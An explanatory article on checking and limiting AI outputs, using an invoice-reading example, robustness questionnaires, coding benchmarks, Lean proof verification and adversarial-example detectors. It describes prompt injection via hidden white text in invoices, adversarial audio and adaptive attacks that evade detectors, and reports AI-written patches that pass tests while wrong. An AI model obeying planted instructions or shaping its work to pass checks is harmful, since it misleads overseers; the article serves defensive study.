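# Checking and limiting the outputs of AI systems as protection against errors and attacks

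## What an output check is, and the argument for it

An output check is any step that limits, validates, corrects or rejects what an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces before anyone acts on it. Engineers also call it post-processing. Examples include an editor reading a machine translation before it goes to print and a line of code that stops a heating controller from setting the temperature to 90 degrees. People add these checks because developers cannot foresee every error a model will make, and because some people try to cause errors.

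### Models, outputs and two sources of error

A model is a program that gets its rules from data instead of having a person write them. To make a model that can tell a dog from a horse, developers run a training procedure over many labelled pictures. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly fit the labels. The data given to the finished model is called the input, and the result it produces is called the output. For example, a spam filter takes in an email and produces one of two labels, while a translation program takes in a sentence and produces a sentence in another language.

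The output space is the set of all outputs a system could produce for a task. The spam filter's output space has two members, and the translator's has too many to list. Text, numbers, plans and the path a car should steer are dynamic outputs, meaning that they are many and varied, while classification is a choice from a short fixed list. A system can have a huge number of possible inputs and very few possible outputs. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives the figures for LeNet-5, an early neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, which makes 6,272 bits and therefore 2^6272 possible pictures, but it has only ten possible answers.

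Some errors come from natural perturbations, which are unintended changes in the input, such as rain on a camera image or noise behind a voice recording. Others come from targeted attacks, in which somebody builds an input to make the model produce the output they want. The preface to Deutsche Telekom's *Whitepaper on Robust AI Assessment* (Manuela Mackert and Manuel Mikoleit, 2021) describes a drone that projects traffic signs onto the road for fractions of a second and a self-driving car that obeys them. Researchers had already done this in the laboratory. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes how attackers hide instructions in ordinary websites, emails or code files, which a model that reads the text may follow.

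Attackers can cause errors deliberately. If they know a model's internals, they can calculate which small change to an input will shift the output most. Otherwise, they can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that. Berghoff and colleagues explain that an input that fools the substitute often fools the original too.

### A system that reads invoices

A company might receive invoices as scans and PDF files. A model reads each one and outputs the supplier, date, amount and bank account number, and accounting software then makes the payment. The output space is large. The amount alone has about ten million possible values if it can be any sum up to 99,999.99 euros.

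The model can return wrong data because of an accident or an attack. A crease in the paper might hide a decimal point, so that the model reads 1,840.00 as 184,000. Or a fraudster might send a PDF containing an instruction to the model to return a different account number, written in white text on a white background so that a clerk can't see it.

The company can clean the input, for instance by straightening the scan or refusing unusual file types. It can also make the model more robust by adding creased and smudged invoices to the training data, or by training it on prepared attack inputs paired with the right answers (adversarial training). An output check instead examines the model's answer before the company pays, regardless of whether a crease, a fraudster or bad luck produced it.

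An output check can give a strong guarantee when someone can state the requirement exactly. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot has to stack blocks in a given order. The language model GPT-4 proposes a plan, and a separate program approves it only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal. The robot therefore executes only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposes invalid ones. Invoices are harder to check, because no program can work out from first principles what a supplier is owed.

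A check can instead test a fairly standard set of properties. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, lists format, range and plausibility of values, business rules, and consistency with the input. For the invoice reader, a check could confirm that the date is a real date, the amount is below a ceiling, the supplier is on file, and the account number occurs in the document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds that the line items must sum to the stated total and the invoice date must come before the due date, both of which can be tested from the invoice alone. SE-ML also recommends that the check share no code or trained parameters with the model, so that one corrupted update cannot disable both.

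A check's plausible set is the set of outputs it accepts for a given input and context. We measure how well a check works by its detection rate, the share of wrong outputs it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it rejects. For example, a ceiling of ten euros would catch nearly every misread large amount, but it would make the system useless because it would also reject every correct amount above ten euros.

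Most developers seem to do something of this kind. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, examined 45 open-source projects in high-risk fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where a model made or shaped decisions. Forty of them processed the model's output before using it. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most common step, output structuring (13 cases), typically means pulling an answer into the required format with text patterns. Rules drawn from knowledge of the field, such as a ban on prescribing two incompatible drugs together, accounted for 11 cases.

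### What happens when a check fails

When an output fails a check, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does instead of using the output. The simplest fallback is to reject the output and stop, which leaves the invoice unpaid until someone notices.

The system can also clip the output to a limit. If a driving model outputs a higher acceleration than the car can deliver, software can substitute the maximum. Clipping suits quantities where a nearby value is nearly as good. It works badly for invoices, because an amount misread as 184,000 and clipped to a ceiling of 50,000 is still wrong but now looks normal.

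A retry runs the model again, perhaps with a note about what failed. Nine of the cases that Arshid and colleagues found involve such a loop. One developer's system, for example, tests a trading strategy on past data, adjusts it and tests it again. A retry helps when the error was a fluke, but a lasting cause, such as a crease in the page, will still be there the second time.

A safe default replaces the output with something cautious. *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (2026) describes a check on models that estimate whether a light signal will arrive in good enough quality. The check either accepts a decision or defers it. A deferred decision does not take effect, and the network may fall back on a conservative configuration. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* points out that a monitor watching a moving robot or car has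 to hand over to the fallback early enough for it to prevent the harm.

The system can also refer the case to a person. One medical project in the sample of Arshid and colleagues pauses its workflow when a diagnosis from an image needs approval, and waits for a professional to confirm or reject it. Referral is not always possible, for example in a car that drives itself under all conditions, which by definition has no driver to ask.

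Deferring decisions to people reduces automation, though sometimes only slightly. For comparison, the optical-network paper tests a simple rule that defers the decisions the model is least certain about. On one dataset, deferring about half a per cent of decisions cut the false-positive rate by 44 per cent and the false-negative rate by 55 per cent. Deferring 6.5 per cent cut them by 87 and 100 per cent respectively. Most of the benefit came from the first few deferrals, which helps limit the cost of staff to handle them.

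### The Deutsche Telekom argument

How much protection does all this buy? Deutsche Telekom gave an early and unusually explicit answer. Its white paper sets out a questionnaire of 35 questions for the company's own AI projects. Eleven estimate how robust a system ought to be and 24 how robust it is, where "robust" means, among other things, that neither natural perturbations nor attacks significantly influence its decisions. One of the 24 asks what happens after the model has done its work. The reasons for asking it, gathered from that question and its neighbours, come to six premises:

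1. Every model will sometimes be wrong.
2. Limiting a model's outputs acts as an indirect plausibility check.
3. This helps against both natural perturbations and targeted attacks, whereas limiting inputs does almost nothing against attacks.
4. It adds little where few outputs are possible, as in classification.
5. Most uses of AI have dynamic outputs.
6. Human review and fixed rules protect better than stochastic filters, and stochastic filters protect better than no standard process.

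If all six hold, an output check is quite useful in most systems, and a project should preferably have a person or a fixed rule do the checking.

Deutsche Telekom bases its claim that every model errs on the "no free lunch" theorem, which it takes to mean that possible inputs are nearly unlimited while a model correctly understands only a finite part of them. This is a loose use of the theorem. The theorem is that no method of optimisation or learning does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. It does not imply that a particular model must fail at a particular task, and a model with a short list of possible inputs could get every one of them right.

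Berghoff and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect errors. Real pictures of traffic signs are a tiny fraction of all the images a camera could deliver, so training leaves out most possible inputs, and the boundaries a model learns between answers are only approximate. A harmless input that differs enough from the training data can fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and an attacker can search for such an input. Errors are therefore very likely in any complex model, though not mathematically certain, and that likelihood is enough to support the argument for output checks.

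The word "indirect" in the second premise means that the check does not compare the output with the truth, since a system that already had the right amount would not need a model to read it. A limit describes only what a reasonable answer could look like, so it catches only errors that don't fit that description. With a ceiling of 50,000 euros, an output of 184,000 fails the check, but a misreading of 1,840 as 1,480 passes.

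Deutsche Telekom acknowledges that strictly restricting inputs makes a system considerably more robust when developers can predict the range of valid ones, but holds that this works mainly against natural variation and typing errors. The white paper gives no reason. A likely one is that attackers can make a harmful input look ordinary enough to pass an input check, but their attack succeeds only if the output is wrong. An output check therefore has something to find, but it may not find it, because an adaptive attacker, who knows about the check and plans around it, will aim for a wrong output inside the plausible set. Deutsche Telekom's dismissal of input measures also seems too broad, since some developers compress images specifically to remove the fine detail typical of attacks.

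Classification is an exception because a wrong label can still be a permitted one. If an attack makes a model label a dog as a cat, restricting the model to the list of permitted answers excludes nothing, since both labels are on the list. Deutsche Telekom asserts the fifth premise, that most uses are not like this, without giving a count of uses. Elsewhere, the same questionnaire deducts a point from systems with nearly unlimited outputs, such as freely generated text, because their decisions are hard to trace. The two judgements are compatible, because a system that can go wrong in more ways is riskier, and a limit can exclude more of its errors.

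The answer scale ranks the kinds of check, giving a project 2 points for a human plausibility check or for rigid, rule-based post-processing, 1 point for stochastic post-processing and 0 for no standardised process. A fixed rule, such as the test that an invoice's line items must sum to the total, is written in advance and gives the same verdict on the same output and context every time. A stochastic filter bases its verdict on probabilities, sampling or a trained model. An example would be a second model that scores how typical an invoice is for its supplier.

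Deutsche Telekom offers little support for preferring rules beyond a comparison to input cleaning, about which it makes the same claim. The closest it comes to a reason for preferring people is under a different question, about systems that only advise a human decision-maker, where it says that people usually check their decisions for plausibility without noticing. The scale does not rank people against rules, since they share one answer. Because the points for an answer are multiplied by the question's weight in an overall score, either one counts exactly twice as much as a stochastic filter.

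None of these numbers was measured. The authors drew on published research and interviews with experts and users. They set the weights by comparing questions in pairs, then adjusted the results after further interviews. They tried the questionnaire on 12 internal projects and report that the scores agreed with the experts' own estimates. This is a weak test because experts' estimates had gone into the scores. The white paper reports no count of how many wrong outputs a rule, a person or a filter caught. The authors say that the work was not peer reviewed and that the weights in particular may need improvement. The argument is best read as informed professional opinion, which is reasonable only as a starting point.

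### Defences outside the model

Security specialists support the more general idea behind output checks, that a model should not have to protect itself. In 2020, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) complained that almost all research on defending AI focused on defences inside the AI system. They argued that these defences were necessary but formed "a last line of defence" that other mechanisms should reinforce.

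Berghoff and colleagues wanted several defences at different levels, mainly because attackers adapt. Attackers had broken many published defences once they knew how those worked, so the group followed a rule from cryptography and assumed that the attacker knows the method. No single defence against AI-specific attacks survived that assumption. At a border crossing, a guard who watches a row of face-recognition gates may notice a disguise that fools the software but wouldn't fool a human. Several differently built models can also process the same input, and if they disagree, the system can raise an alarm and switch to a safe state. Berghoff and colleagues also thought that reliably detecting an attack might be more realistic than preventing it. The suspicious input would then go to another system or a person.

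This only partly supports Deutsche Telekom's position. Some of these measures are output checks, but others, such as background checks on developers and digital signatures on training data, have nothing to do with outputs. The BSI authors also do not argue that protection grows with the number of possible outputs. Their warning about attackers with knowledge of the defence applies as much to output checks as to defences inside the model.

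The office has since given similar advice on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and text-reading software. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which the BSI wrote with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, recommends limiting such systems' access rights and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. Under this advice, the model in the invoice reader could propose a payment but not release it.

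## Plausible and correct outputs

An output is correct if it gives the user what the task calls for. There may be only one correct output, such as the amount on an invoice, or many, such as translations of a letter. An output is plausible if a check accepts it. The plausible outputs are usually not the same as the correct ones. A perfect check would accept exactly the correct outputs, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write one.

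### Four cases

Suppose the invoice reader has a single check, a ceiling of 50,000 euros on the amount. Four things can happen:

- Right and accepted: the model reads 1,840 euros as 1,840, and the company pays.
- Right and rejected: the model correctly reads 62,000 euros for a new machine, and the check stops the payment.
- Wrong and rejected: the model reads 1,840 as 184,000, and the check stops the payment.
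- Wrong and accepted: the model reads 1,840 as 1,480, and nobody notices until the supplier complains.

A rejection proves that an output is wrong if the plausible set contains every correct output. The rule that a date must exist nearly meets this condition, since an invoice would show 31 February only if the supplier mistyped the date. The ceiling doesn't, because some real invoices exceed it. Lowering it would catch more misreadings but also stop more real invoices. The company can avoid this trade-off with better information about the particular case. If it has a purchase order for 1,840 euros, the check can require that amount and reject 1,480.

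### Why rare errors make alarms unreliable

The value of a check depends on how often the model errs. If a company's model misreads 5 per cent of 10,000 invoices, it produces 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 correct ones. A check with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent catches 400 of the errors and wrongly rejects 190 correct outputs. The company accepts the other 9,410 outputs, of which 100, or about 1.1 per cent, are wrong.

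Suppose a better model misreads only 10 invoices, or 0.1 per cent. The same check catches about 8 of them and rejects about 200 correct outputs.

| | Model errs on 5% | Model errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 9,310 | 9,790 |
| Right and rejected | 190 | 200 |
| Wrong and rejected | 400 | 8 |
| Wrong and accepted | 100 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 68% | under 4% |

If the model's error rate is e, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f, the share of alarms that flag real errors is de / (de + f(1 − e)). With this check, most alarms are false when the model gets fewer than about 2.4 per cent of invoices wrong.

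This affects how much work the fallback requires for each error caught. If a clerk needs five minutes for each rejected invoice, the worse model creates about 49 hours of work, or seven minutes per error caught. The better model creates only 17 hours of work, but more than two hours per error caught. Spending two hours is worthwhile to stop a payment of 184,000 euros, but not to correct a date that nobody uses. A company that improves its model may therefore need to make its checks more precise as well. For half of the better model's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

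Cheaper fallbacks don't fully solve this. Running the model again costs almost nothing, but if the first answer was right, the second will probably be the same, and a fixed rule will reject it again. Stopping without a review would leave about 200 correct invoices unpaid to block 8 wrong ones.

### Comparing outputs with the source and with each other

Tests of format and range accept the widest sets of outputs as plausible. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026), the source contains the identifier BF-1HTJ0, ending in a zero, but the model writes BF-1HTJO, ending in the letter O. A test for letters and digits would accept both. Comparing the output with the source exposes the error, and the same comparison can accept 03.11.2024 as another way of writing 2024-11-03.

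Sigloch and Benzmüller built such comparisons into a system that helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. It detected over 83 per cent of unsupported details such as dates and identifiers. For free text, where the software could only score how similar two statements were in meaning, it detected 72 per cent. But the comparison needs a reliable copy of the source. A digital PDF usually contains one, but the text of a scanned invoice comes from a model, so a crease in the paper can cause errors in both the output and the text used to check it.

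For some tasks there is no source to compare with, because nobody knows the answer yet. A check can still look for contradictions between outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts football results. If the model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. More generally, when two inputs are related in a known way, the correct answers to them must also be related in a known way. If the model's answers aren't, at least one is wrong.

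Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Turning or reflecting a position without pawns or castling does not change who should win, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In another test, they played the move that Leela recommended and had it score the position again. In one position from a master-level game, the estimated chance of winning fell from 68 per cent to zero, because the recommended move was a blunder. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

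Fluri and colleagues mostly chose relations that always hold to reduce false alarms, accepting that they would find fewer errors. A contradiction still doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a supplier's monthly statement doesn't match the sum of its invoices, either the model has misread one of the documents or the supplier has added wrongly, and someone has to find out which. A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass the check. If a crease hides the decimal point, two readings of the same scan may both give 184,000.

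### Tests for generated code

A test checks computer code by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the one a programmer expects. This is much closer to checking correctness than a range limit is, but only for the inputs tested.

Researchers in automatic program repair already use "plausible" in this sense. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch (a change to existing code) plausible if it passes a given set of tests, and correct if the patched software does what it is supposed to do in every situation it will meet.

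The largest recent measurement of how often AI-written patches pass their tests but are wrong is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It covered 11,041 patches by 30 leading AI coding systems, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Stricter tests, written using GPT-5, rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78 per cent. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

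One task shows how a wrong patch can pass its test. The web framework Django had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text and still passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues built their stricter tests in stages. They first added tests for lines of code that the earlier tests had skipped, which raised the number of tasks in which the tests caught a bad patch only from 190 to 198. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and write tests to catch those, which raised the number to 251. Of the 100 rejected patches they examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

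The figure of one in five depends on the new tests being right. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their tests required details of the reference solution that a correct patch didn't need. They corrected these tests before counting, but some errors may remain. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, got a lower figure with a different method. They compared the behaviour of passing patches from three AI systems with that of the human-written fixes. They found that 29.6 per cent of the patches behaved differently, which need not be an error. They inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 certainly wrong, and estimated from this that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. That estimate is probably low, since Wu and colleagues note that 51 of the 77 remained uncertain and only four were clearly correct.

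Between a ninth and a fifth of the patches that passed were probably wrong. The patches all came from systems available by the end of 2025, and newer systems may do better.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the SWE-bench tests. This higher figure isn't an error rate, because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor style. They also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had accepted, and METR's estimate adjusts for that.

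Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 problems. The gap isn't surprising, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to have faulty tests.

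The same benchmark can have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests require details that the task doesn't ask for, while others accept incomplete fixes. Making all the tests stricter or looser would fix one fault and worsen the other.

In ordinary use there may be no tests for a new problem, so developers have a model write them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used such tests to filter AI-written fixes. Of the fixes the filter accepted, 47.8 per cent were correct, but it rejected four-fifths of all the correct fixes. If the fallback is to have a programmer do the work, using the filter could easily be worse than having none.

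Retries can weaken a check further. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues report, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed AI-written tests, but 50 of those failed a separate set of tests that the system had not seen. The system then used the results of the visible tests to revise its patches. Afterwards 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The retries yielded a net gain of 8 working patches and 14 broken ones that passed the visible tests. Not every retry loop does harm, but a loop that runs until the output passes will favour outputs that pass, whether or not they are correct. Developers can keep some tests out of the loop and run them only at the end.

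The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Some early repair experiments on the programming language PHP used the patched version of PHP to help evaluate its own test results. Following SE-ML's advice to keep a check separate from what it checks would have prevented this.

### Machine-checked proofs

The gap between plausible and correct outputs is smallest in formal mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program called a checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it was extremely hard, because the checker doesn't need to find the proof or judge whether an idea is promising.

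The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, having produced it with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the points at which a certain function, zeta, equals zero. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

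The people who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the proof was valid. To check validity, they used several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, because a bug in one could let a false proof through. Two of these programs have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not affect. The fastest program took under four minutes on a large computer, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

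No person could have read 17 million lines in a day. There are also far more possible texts of that length than possible outputs from an invoice reader, yet a wrong proof had almost no chance of passing. Such a check was possible because there was an exact standard for each step.

Checkers can fail to accept a correct proof. Sutherland reports that older versions of two checkers could not check this proof because they did not support a construction it used. Another checker reached its default time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once he raised the limit. These false alarms were easy to resolve because the programs reported why they had stopped.

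A checker cannot confirm that a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This error would do little damage, because the statement is false and no proof of it would pass. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass.

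In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that the code proved the conjecture.

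The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is a single line in Mathlib that experts had examined long before the proof existed. Even so, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they overlooked the point s = 1 in the first version. Zeta has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem, and the statement now excludes the point.

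According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person still has to read about twenty lines to know what Alpöge's release proves, including its results on related functions. Other theorems require far more reading. To confirm the statement of a recent machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

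An invoice check can have the same gap on a smaller scale. Suppose the check requires the model's amount to equal the total printed on the invoice, but the company has already paid a deposit of 500 euros. The model reads the total correctly, the check passes, and the company overpays by 500 euros.

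## Why the number of possible outputs matters

How often a wrong output happens to be plausible depends on how many wrong outputs are possible and how many of them the check accepts. Deutsche Telekom's fourth premise, that limiting outputs adds little where few are possible, concerns these numbers, so we can test it first with arithmetic and then against experiments.

### The share of errors a check can catch

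Let K be the number of possible outputs and m the number of plausible ones. Suppose that exactly one output is correct and that the check accepts it. That leaves K − 1 wrong outputs, of which the check accepts m − 1 and rejects K − m. If every wrong output is equally likely, the detection rate is

(K − m) / (K − 1)

The smallest case is a yes/no decision, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate, where K is 2. If both answers are plausible, m is also 2 and the check catches no errors. If only one answer is plausible, the check settles the question and the company doesn't need the model. For example, when the payment records already show the same invoice number from the same supplier, the answer has to be yes. If the records settle a tenth of all cases, and the model errs as often in those as in the rest, the check catches a tenth of the errors.

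A program that reads traffic signs has more possible outputs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a standard collection of photographs, sorts signs into 43 classes. If 40 of them could appear on an ordinary road, a check that excludes the other three catches 3 of the 42 possible wrong labels, or 7 per cent. If the car's map shows that it is on a motorway, and only 10 of the classes could appear there, a check on the same model catches 33 of the 42, or 79 per cent.

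Real errors are not equally likely, however. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested models trained on this collection, the better of which read 99 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. In one test, some combination of shifting and rescaling changed the label for 14.5 per cent of the images that a model had read correctly. Stickers on the signs caused far more errors. A model probably confuses a damaged or badly lit sign mostly with signs that look like it, such as one speed limit with another. If 100 and 120 are both plausible on a motorway, the check misses that confusion every time.

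The amount on an invoice, with its ten million possible values, shows how much the formula's detection rate can differ from the actual one. If a supplier's invoices always come to between 1,000 and 2,000 euros, a check can accept only the 100,001 amounts in that range, and the formula gives a detection rate of 99 per cent. But suppose the correct amount is 1,840.00 and the model misreads one digit. Each of the six digits can be misread in nine ways, which makes 54 possible errors. Only the nine that change the first digit put the amount outside the range, so the check catches 17 per cent of them. The check always catches a lost decimal point, because that error multiplies the amount by 100 and takes it out of the range.

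In bank account numbers, likely errors are easier to catch than random ones. A German account number in the international IBAN format consists of the letters DE, two check digits and 18 more digits. To test it, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces D with 13 and E with 14, and divides the result by 97. The number is valid only if the remainder is 1. The example number DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 becomes 370400440532013000131489, which leaves a remainder of 1. If a scanner reads the 5 as a 6, the remainder is 54 and the check rejects the number.

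About one string of digits in 97 passes this test, so it catches about 99 per cent of random errors. It catches every error in which one digit is misread. Such an error changes the long number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten, and because 97 is prime and divides neither factor, the remainder must change. For the same reason, the test catches any swap of two neighbouring digits. It doesn't protect against a fraudster who substitutes their own account number, because that number is genuine and has correct check digits.

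| Output and check | K | m | Detection rate, all errors equally likely | Detection rate, a more likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice, both answers plausible | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic sign on an ordinary road | 43 | 40 | 7% | 0% (limit of 100 read as 120) |
| Traffic sign on a motorway | 43 | 10 | 79% | 0% (limit of 100 read as 120) |
| Amount of 1,840.00, ceiling of 50,000 | 10 million | 5 million | 50% | 0% (one misread digit) |
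| Amount of 1,840.00, range of 1,000 to 2,000 | 10 million | 100,001 | 99% | 17% (one misread digit) |
| German account number, check digits | 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁸ | 99% | 100% (one misread digit) |

The motorway check, with 43 possible outputs, detects a larger share of errors than the ceiling on amounts, with ten million. When the number of possible outputs, K, is large, the detection rate is close to 1 − m/K, where m is the number of plausible outputs. The rate therefore depends on the share of outputs that are plausible, and K alone only sets an upper limit. If at least one wrong output is plausible, m is at least 2, and the detection rate for equally likely errors cannot exceed (K − 2)/(K − 1). This limit is 0 for two outputs, 50 per cent for three, 89 per cent for ten and 98 per cent for 43. Going from two outputs to a few dozen therefore raises the limit greatly, but going from a few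 dozen to ten million barely changes it.

When errors are not equally likely, the detection rate is the total probability of the wrong outputs outside the plausible set. A developer can't calculate this from K and m alone, and has to know which errors the model makes.

### When two answers agree

The number of possible outputs also affects how much we learn from comparing two answers to the same question. Suppose two models independently misread an invoice, and each is equally likely to give any of the wrong outputs. If there are K possible outputs, K − 1 of them are wrong, so the two answers match with probability 1/(K − 1). With two possible outputs, they always match. With 43, they match in 2.4 per cent of cases, and with ten million, almost never.

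If each answer is wrong with probability e, both are right with probability (1 − e)², and both are wrong and identical with probability e²/(K − 1). The share of matching answers that are wrong is the second of these divided by the sum of both:

| | 2 outputs | 43 outputs | 10 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer wrong 5% of the time | 0.28% | 0.007% | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| Each answer wrong 50% of the time | 50% | 2.3% | 1 in 10 million |

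If two models are guessing, their agreement on a yes/no question is no evidence that they are right. Agreement on an amount in euros would be almost conclusive, even between models that are wrong half the time. When the models are usually right, agreement is useful even with only two possible outputs, because if one model is wrong, the other will usually be right and their answers will differ.

All this depends on the errors being independent, which they aren't if a crease misleads both models in the same way. If one invoice in a hundred has such a crease, about 1 per cent of matching answers are wrong, whether there are 43 possible outputs or ten million. The same limit applies to stochastic filters that sample one model several times and compare the answers.

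### Experiments on outputs with many parts

A check has more to compare when an output has many parts. Several groups have used this to detect targeted attacks on images and sound. None of them varied the number of possible outputs while keeping everything else the same, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether that number matters.

They mostly report AUC, the area under a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect check scores 100 per cent.

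*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies models that give every pixel of a street scene one of 19 labels, such as road, car or pedestrian. Its check cuts two overlapping squares out of the picture, runs the model on each, and compares the labels in the overlap. The overlap contains at least 200,000 pixels, so the number of ways to label it has more than 250,000 digits. The two sets of labels mostly agree on normal pictures. An attack calculated for the whole picture tends to lose its effect when the model is given only part of it, and then the labels differ.

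The attacks made the models output a picture of Hello Kitty, a plain colour or an empty road instead of the real street. On 500 street scenes, the check had an AUC of 92 to 97 per cent with one pair of squares and 100 per cent with five pairs against one of the two attack methods. The AUC stayed near 100 per cent when Xiao and colleagues aimed the attack at randomly chosen squares as well as at the whole picture.

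Xiao and colleagues also tried comparing the labels with those for a blurred copy of the picture. This worked about as well at first, but an attack that took the blurring into account cut the AUC to zero in some tests. Both checks compared outputs from the same enormous space, so its size can't explain why only the comparison of squares kept working. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it did because the squares were chosen at random and the attacker could not prepare for all of them. Somebody who wanted to erase a single pedestrian would have to change far fewer labels than these attacks did, and the two squares might then disagree too little to raise an alarm.

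Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, applied a similar idea to speech. Their check transcribes the first half of a recording on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. For one normal recording, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats" and the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half gave "he goes cancer". On 50 recordings from each of two collections, the check had AUCs of 93 and 94 per cent.

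The same paper includes a task with few possible outputs, in which a model recognises ten one-word commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". Yang and colleagues did not try their check on this task because a one-second recording has no obvious relation between its parts to test. This fits the premise quite well, although the short input may be as much the reason as the small number of outputs.

The check was weaker against attackers who knew where it would cut the recording. If they made both the first half and the whole recording produce the words they wanted, the AUC fell to 61 per cent. Cutting at a random point brought it back up to 89 per cent. Although a transcript can be any sentence, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented this defence with attacks designed for it, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

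### Objects in a scene

A photograph of a street usually contains several objects, and some combinations are more likely than others. For example, stop signs often stand near crossings, but speed limit signs usually don't. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a system to learn such relations and flag objects whose labels did not fit their appearance and surroundings. They tested it on two collections of photographs, with 20 and 80 kinds of object, against six attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or made one appear. The system's AUC was between 87 and 99 per cent.

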